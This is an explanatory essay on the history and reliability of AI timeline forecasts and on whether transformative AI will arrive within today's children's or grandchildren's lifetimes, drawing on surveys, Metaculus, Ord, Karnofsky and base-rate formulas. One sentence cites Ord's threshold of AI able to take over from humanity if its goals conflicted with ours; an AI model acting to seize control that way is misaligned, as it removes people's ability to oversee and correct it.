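Lack of feedback explains large errors and wide disagreement about distant dates, but not whether forecasts will be too early or too late. If feedback matters, forecasts should improve when people learn the results within a year. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 fit this, since they were good after the surprises of 2022, but the Hypermind forecasters had seen the same surprises and still badly underestimated the next MMLU score.

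Feedback on a technical problem also differs from feedback on forecasts. Wilbur Wright learned from each wing test whether his design worked, but not how many more tests he would need.

### Choosing a distance that sounds reasonable

Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, holds that people always predict transformative AI about 30 years ahead. Alexander explains that the number is attractive because 30 years is long enough that nobody will ask which current project will succeed, and short enough that the forecaster needn't name an obstacle that will hold AI back. The forecaster will also probably have retired by then, though the audience may still be alive to see it.

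This habit alone could produce the change from early to late errors in the table. Suppose a technology arrives in 2025 and forecasters always say it is 30 years away. In 1960 they predict 1990, which is 35 years too early. In 1995 they happen to be right. In 2015 they predict 2045, which is 20 years too late. They seem to have become more cautious, although they have given the same answer every time.

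The evidence for the law is mixed. In a small and unrepresentative collection of public predictions, the dates cluster somewhat at 15 to 25 years away rather than 30. Between 2016 and 2022, survey panels' predicted dates for narrow milestones moved about half a year later for each year that passed. But researchers changed their answers when they saw better systems. Their average predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey, which contradicts the law.

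Fusion has its own version of the law, an old joke that it is 30 years away and always will be. In both 2006 and 2024, research at ITER was due to start in ten years. But those dates came from engineering schedules, so repeated delays can produce the same pattern as a habit of predicting round numbers of years.

### Rewards for optimism and for doubt

Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, admitted to *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had exaggerated to get money. When funding was scarce, he said, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." Executives have similar reasons to promise early dates, because investors and customers pay for products that seem close. Such promises carry little risk because, as John Pierce pointed out in 1961, nobody can prove that something in the distant future will not happen.

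People can also benefit from expressing doubt. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that his field had always been on "the border of crackpottery". Scientists in such a field protect their reputations by avoiding bold dates, which may partly explain why so few people published predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Critics who wrongly predict a distant date are no more likely than mistaken enthusiasts to suffer for it.

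Rewards of this kind best explain the public statements in the table, especially those about robotaxis and office jobs. Selection has a similar effect on published predictions, even if every forecaster is honest. Rewards are the weakest explanation for the contest forecasts, because participants won money or rank for accuracy and had little reason to please an audience, yet they still gave almost no chance to the score that AI went on to achieve on MATH.

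It is hard to measure how much money distorts a particular forecast, because people who profit from AI often know more about it. An executive who predicts rapid progress may be selling a product, or may have seen a model that outsiders haven't. Admissions that go against the forecaster's interest are more convincing. For example, the team behind AI 2027 reported in February 2026 that progress had been slower than in their scenario.

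Alexander warns against adjusting other people's forecasts to correct for such biases. People who think AI will soon arrive suspect sceptics of clinging to the status quo, and sceptics suspect them of falling for hype, so each side adjusts the forecast in the direction it already preferred. Many forecasters have also tried to allow for their own biases, so a reader who adjusts the result may be repeating a correction the forecaster has already made.

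### Standards that change after a machine succeeds

People often stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the New York Times proposed Go as the next challenge. When AlphaGo won at Go, few people concluded that computers had become generally intelligent.

Deep Blue showed that a program could play chess well without being generally intelligent, which was a good reason to change the standard for chess. Such a change is less fair if the only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it than if someone can explain what the test failed to measure. The case for the change is stronger still if they gave that explanation before the machine passed.

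The standards for what counts as advanced AI also fall. Cotra required less of transformative AI in 2022 than she had in 2020, which moved her predicted date earlier. She explained the change, but the executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no definition to compare with an older one.

Changing standards affect how people grade a forecast more than how they make it. A critic can make a correct prediction seem too early by raising the standard, and an enthusiast can make a failed one seem correct by lowering it. This is a serious problem for predictions of general intelligence and the Turing test. It hardly affects predictions about the contests, whose rules were fixed in advance, or solar capacity, which anyone can count in gigawatts, so the errors in those predictions were real.

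### Amara's law

Roy Amara, an American futurist, said that we tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Assuming that growth is linear could cause both errors. Suppose a technology's effect doubles every few years, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Someone excited by its launch expects it to grow by 4 each time, to 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. This forecast is too high for the first four periods and much too low by the sixth. The people who estimated coronavirus cases made both errors within five days.

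The first half of Amara's law fits the predictions about drivers and radiologists. It also fits the predictions of AI's founders, if twenty years counts as the short run. But it fails for test scores and AI revenue, which forecasters underestimated even one year ahead. Amara was talking about a technology's effects, so his law may not cover test scores, but revenue is harder to exclude.

There is less evidence for the second half of Amara's law, that people underestimate long-run effects. The growth of solar power fits, and so does Hut's hundred-year estimate for Go, though Go is a technical milestone rather than an effect on society. AI's long-run effects on society haven't happened yet, so nobody can say whether people are underestimating them. Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were about as likely to be too late as too early, but they excluded forecasts that looked more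 than 20 years ahead, where Amara's law would matter most.

Amara also didn't say when the short run ends. If a predicted effect fails to appear after ten years, a believer in Amara's law can say that the long run hasn't started. The law works best for technologies that eventually succeeded, because those are the ones people remember. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener thought it very likely that people would be able to hibernate for hours or days by 2000, which still looks like an overestimate more than half a century later.

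## Whether consequential AI will arrive within children's or grandchildren's lifetimes

A child born in 2026 who lives to 84 will die in 2110. A grandchild born thirty years later who lives as long will die in 2140. The claim that AI will have large effects on society within children's lifetimes therefore covers the next 84 years, or 114 years if we count grandchildren. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2090 can both accept the claim.

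The claim also needs a threshold for "large effects". In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests calling AI transformative once it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress, or become able to take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours.

### Who has made the claim

Stuart Russell recounts his off-the-record remark about his children's lifetime in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In passages from the book that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, Russell puts his timeline at "say eighty years", or until about 2099, and calls it considerably more conservative than a typical AI researcher's. He is fairly confident that people have some breathing space because he thinks superintelligence needs several major breakthroughs.

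Press reports have made his timeline sound shorter. Youth Time's *Will machines overtake humans or modern robots are less dangerous than 2-year-old* reports that he predicted at a session in Davos that robots would overtake humans "during the near future", though the phrase may be the magazine's own. On the same panel, the psychologist Alison Gopnik replied that computers were not yet as smart as a two-year-old.

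Russell's claim is about superintelligence, but AI could have large effects without it. When an interviewer for the World Economic Forum (2015) asked whether robots were taking over, he answered separately for three timescales. In the near term he worried about autonomous weapons, and in the medium term about whether robots would take people's jobs.

An article on AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI safety, says that experts on the whole think human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime". Further down, it says only that the forecasts agree this is "plausible" within the lifetimes of most people now alive. An event with a 20% chance is plausible but not likely, so the first claim needs more evidence than the second.

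### What current forecasts imply

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means commercially available AI that outperforms professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance.

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, as do its estimates of a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes more likely than not in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

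The panel also predicted how large AI's effects will be, using a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 35% chance of being at level 8 in 2040, a 24% chance of level 9 and an 11% chance of level 10. That adds up to a 70% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by the time a child born in 2026 is 14.

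The experts behind these averages disagreed widely. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. Among other things, the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* requires a single system that can reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions. The median date has moved back and forth:

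| Date of the forecast | Median date for the first general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 |

The 2025 date comes from an old copy of the Metaculus question, and the February and March 2026 dates come from copies the Longterm Wiki kept. In October 2026, the middle range on Metaculus was March 2028 to October 2036. A child born in 2026 would be ten at the end of that range.

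Forecasts for a weaker general AI show how far such dates can move. The Decoder once reported that the Metaculus forecast had moved from October 2042 to January 2026 within a year. January 2026 passed without Metaculus declaring that the system had arrived, and by October the forecast was September 2027.

A few of the site's users have also predicted what would follow AGI. They expect that five years after it arrives, the world economy will be growing by about 7.4% a year and only about 40% of Americans will have jobs. Those would be large effects, but only 35 people answered the question on growth and only 28 answered the one on jobs.

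Karnofsky's 2021 estimates in *AI Timelines* look cautious beside these. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He meant AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He found no expert consensus for or against these figures, and no field of experts devoted to the question.

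### Ord's case for wide uncertainty

Ord thinks nobody should hold either short or long AI timelines, because well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must assume that nearly all the others are wrong. Many people known for predicting a particular date are also very uncertain. When Ord wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years.

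Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He gives an 80% chance that it is between three and a hundred years away, which leaves about a 10% chance that it will come after 2126. Although he is very unsure which decade it will come in, his estimates imply a little under a 90% chance that it will arrive within a child's lifetime and a little over 90% within a grandchild's.

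Disagreement is a good reason for a wide range, but it doesn't show where the middle of the range should be. Ord discusses distributions by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI who expects full automation of remote work in about 2045. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than average them. But all three chose to work on the future of AI, and people who make that choice may expect consequential AI earlier than equally well-informed people who don't. Averaging their views would keep any such bias.

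### What if the forecasts are as wrong as Simon's?

Herbert Simon gave computers ten years to win the world chess championship, and they took forty. We can test the lifetime claim by supposing that today's forecasters are making the same mistake, and multiplying each wait by four:

| Forecast | Event | Central date | Date after a fourfold wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019 | Superintelligence | about 2099 | 2339 |
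| Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2060 | 2177 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 2096 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2122 |
| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 2074 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | First general AI | 2030 | 2042 |

The survey's date still falls within the child's lifetime, while the Forecasting Research Institute's falls after the child's death but within the grandchild's lifetime. If we start from 2057, which allows for the chance that AGI doesn't come before 2100, quadrupling the wait gives a date of about 2150, after the grandchild's lifetime as well.

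The survey's date is still a median after correction, so if it were 2096, AI would have only an even chance of arriving by then, and perhaps a little more than that by 2110. The test can therefore show that the claim would still have roughly even odds if the survey were far off, but not that the claim is safe.

There is also no good reason to correct today's forecasts by the error in Simon's chess forecast. It was one person's guess about one board game, and people remember it because it failed so badly. Piet Hut, also guessing about a single game, thought a computer might need a hundred years to win at Go, and it took 19. If we corrected by Hut's error instead, the survey's 18-year wait would shrink to less than four years, and HLMI would arrive in 2027.

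A fourfold delay isn't an absurdly harsh assumption, though. In 1960 Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, which is closer to the lifetime claim than his chess forecast was. Sixty-six years later they still can't, so the wait is already 3.3 times as long as he expected.

### An estimate that ignores what AI can do

Another approach is to estimate the chance of success from how many years have passed without it. This resembles the old puzzle of how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Davidson (2021) adapted this kind of reasoning to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* explains that his model treats each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, *p*.

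We first need to say how plausible each value of *p* was before anyone tried. It is convenient to weight each value in proportion to (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1). If *b* is 1, every value is equally plausible. A higher *b* gives more weight to small values, which suits a problem we expected to be hard. The chance of success in the first year is then 1 ÷ (1 + *b*).

For a known *p*, the chance of failing *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaged over the weights, it becomes:

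chance of *n* failures in a row = *b* ÷ (*n* + *b*)

Suppose *N* years have already failed. The chance that the next *m* fail too is the chance of *N* + *m* failures divided by the chance of *N* failures, or (*N* + *b*) ÷ (*N* + *m* + *b*). Subtracting this from 1 gives:

chance of success in the next *m* years = *m* ÷ (*N* + *m* + *b*)

If AI research began at Dartmouth in 1956, it has lasted 70 years by 2026 (*N* = 70). Suppose a child will live another 84 years (*m* = 84). If the chance of success in the first year of research was one in two (*b* = 1), the chance that consequential AI arrives in the child's lifetime is 84 ÷ (70 + 1 + 84), or 54%. If the first-year chance was one in 300 (*b* = 299), it is 84 ÷ (70 + 299 + 84), or 19%. For a grandchild whose life ends 114 years from now (*m* = 114), the figures are 62% and 24%.

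Seventy years without AGI make a *b* of 299 much more plausible than a *b* of 1. With *b* = 1, researchers would have had an even chance of building AGI in their first year and only a one-in-71 chance of not having built it after seventy. With *b* = 299, the chance of not having built it after seventy years was 81%. Someone who thought the two values equally plausible in 1956 should now assign a probability of about 98% to *b* = 299, so their estimate for the child's lifetime would also be about 19%.

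Davidson's results provide a check. He made them in 2021, when *N* was 65, and Karnofsky reports both his best guesses and his ranges:

| AGI by | Formula, *b* = 1 | Formula, *b* = 299 | Davidson's best guess | Davidson's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 19% | 4% | 8% | 1% to 18% |
| 2060 | 37% | 10% | 13% | 3% to 25% |
| 2100 | 54% | 18% | 20% | 5% to 35% |

The formula with *b* = 299 comes close to Davidson's figure for 2100 but gives only half his figure for 2036. No single *b* reproduces all three of his best guesses. One likely reason is that Davidson also counted trials in researcher-years and in computation. Both have grown quickly, so the next few years contain a larger share of total effort than of total time. He also considered the possibility that AGI is impossible. The formula leaves this out, so its probability approaches 100% over time.

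A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the framework useless because AI research had no clear "first trial", and so no meaningful probability of succeeding on it. The complaint is fair for *b*, which nobody can measure. But anyone who argues that seventy years of failure make success unlikely is also making an assumption about how hard the problem is, and using the formula at least requires them to state it.

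More importantly, the formula also leaves out progress in AI. It would give the same answer if no program had ever played chess, written software or passed an exam. It is a starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI except that AGI hasn't arrived. The forecasts of 80% or more for this century therefore depend on evidence from AI itself, or on the judgment of people who know that evidence.

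Economic history is a less settled starting point for forecasts. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden transformation look unlikely, but over thousands of years growth has mostly accelerated. Karnofsky cites an extrapolation of that longer trend that reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He warns against relying on it much, and says the recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

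### Objections to the claim

Marvin Minsky told an audience in 1961 that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016. If his generation was wrong, current forecasts may be wrong too. Karnofsky replies that AI has had one main period of excessive forecasts of human-level machines, from 1956 to 1973, rather than a new one every few years. The failure of those forecasts is therefore less informative than a long series of failures would be.

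Under the base-rate formula, the years since Minsky's remark should greatly lower the confidence of anyone who thought the problem easy, but should have little effect on someone who always thought it hard. For someone who thought it hard, with *b* = 299, the chance of success within 84 years was 22% in 1961 and is now 19%. For someone who thought it easy, with *b* = 1, the chance has fallen from 93% to 54%.

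Current methods may also stall. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. If he is right, forecasts for the 2030s are probably too early, especially those that extrapolate from these models' recent progress. But consequential AI could still arrive within a child's lifetime through other methods. Russell thought several breakthroughs were still needed, yet expected eighty years to be enough. A child's lifetime is also longer than the whole history of AI research, during which researchers moved from hand-written rules to systems that learn from data.

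In an NZ Herald interview, Russell argues that work on narrow problems can contribute to general AI. He connects LeCun's early work on reading handwriting with advances in speech recognition, object recognition and translation. This supports the idea that a stalled field can recover, but doesn't show how long a recovery would take.

War, regulation or a deliberate slowdown could delay consequential AI even if the methods work. Ord imagines that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main supply of chips, a financial bust may have destroyed today's leading companies, or high unemployment may have led the public to demand strict rules. A twenty-year halt beginning now would move the panel's median from 2050 to 2070, still forty years before the child's death.

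A permanent ban or a collapse of industrial society could prevent consequential AI from arriving within these lifetimes. Dihal considers superintelligence a much smaller risk to our children than having to rub sticks together for fire after a climate catastrophe or a world war. The panel's 80% estimate leaves only 20% for disasters, bans, technical failure and disagreement among panelists about whether AGI has arrived. Anyone who thinks a lasting disaster or ban is fairly likely this century has reason to accept a lower figure.

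### Can such a wide window guide anyone?

A forecast that something will happen by 2110 doesn't help a student choose a degree, but Russell argues that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes him as saying that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work.

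Hanson rejects the comparison because astronomers would know what an asteroid was and where it was going, whereas people worried about superintelligence don't know how future systems will be built or used. He compares them to someone in 1500 who has heard of the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. That person would do better to collect general resources and wait until they knew more. Hanson's advice was stronger when he reviewed the book, before ChatGPT. Researchers can now study fairly general systems directly, although the systems that eventually transform society may work differently.

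Ord recommends planning for several possible arrival dates. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A book that needs five years to have any influence therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. He still thinks governments should prepare for an early arrival, much as a mayor should if a volcano beside the town had a 20% chance of erupting next year. These decisions depend on how likely AI is to arrive in each period, which can't be worked out from the claim that it will arrive within children's or grandchildren's lifetimes.

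### Is AI consequential already?

Some people would say that consequential AI has already arrived. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that the best AI already counts as AGI. A reader of his essay commented that AI is already transformative, because parents of newborns have no idea how to prepare their children for adulthood.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from below, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, so they can't say exactly when they entered it. He thinks it is already debatable whether we are in the cloud. Superintelligence is the clear air above it, which everyone would eventually agree they had reached.

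If the threshold for consequential AI is low, it may already have arrived. Two in five American adults were using generative AI by August 2024, and many people would call that a large effect. But credit cards and the internet also meet that threshold, so meeting it is little help in predicting the future. None of Ord's own examples has happened. AI has not made half of humanity permanently unemployable, and nobody has shown that the worldwide rate of technological progress has doubled.

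An effect as large as electricity's falls between these thresholds, and the panel's experts gave it a 70% chance by 2040. Historians could argue for decades about whether AI had reached it. Someone who wants to test the lifetime claim should therefore choose a measure now, such as the share of adults in paid work or the growth rate of the world economy, and write down what value would confirm the claim.
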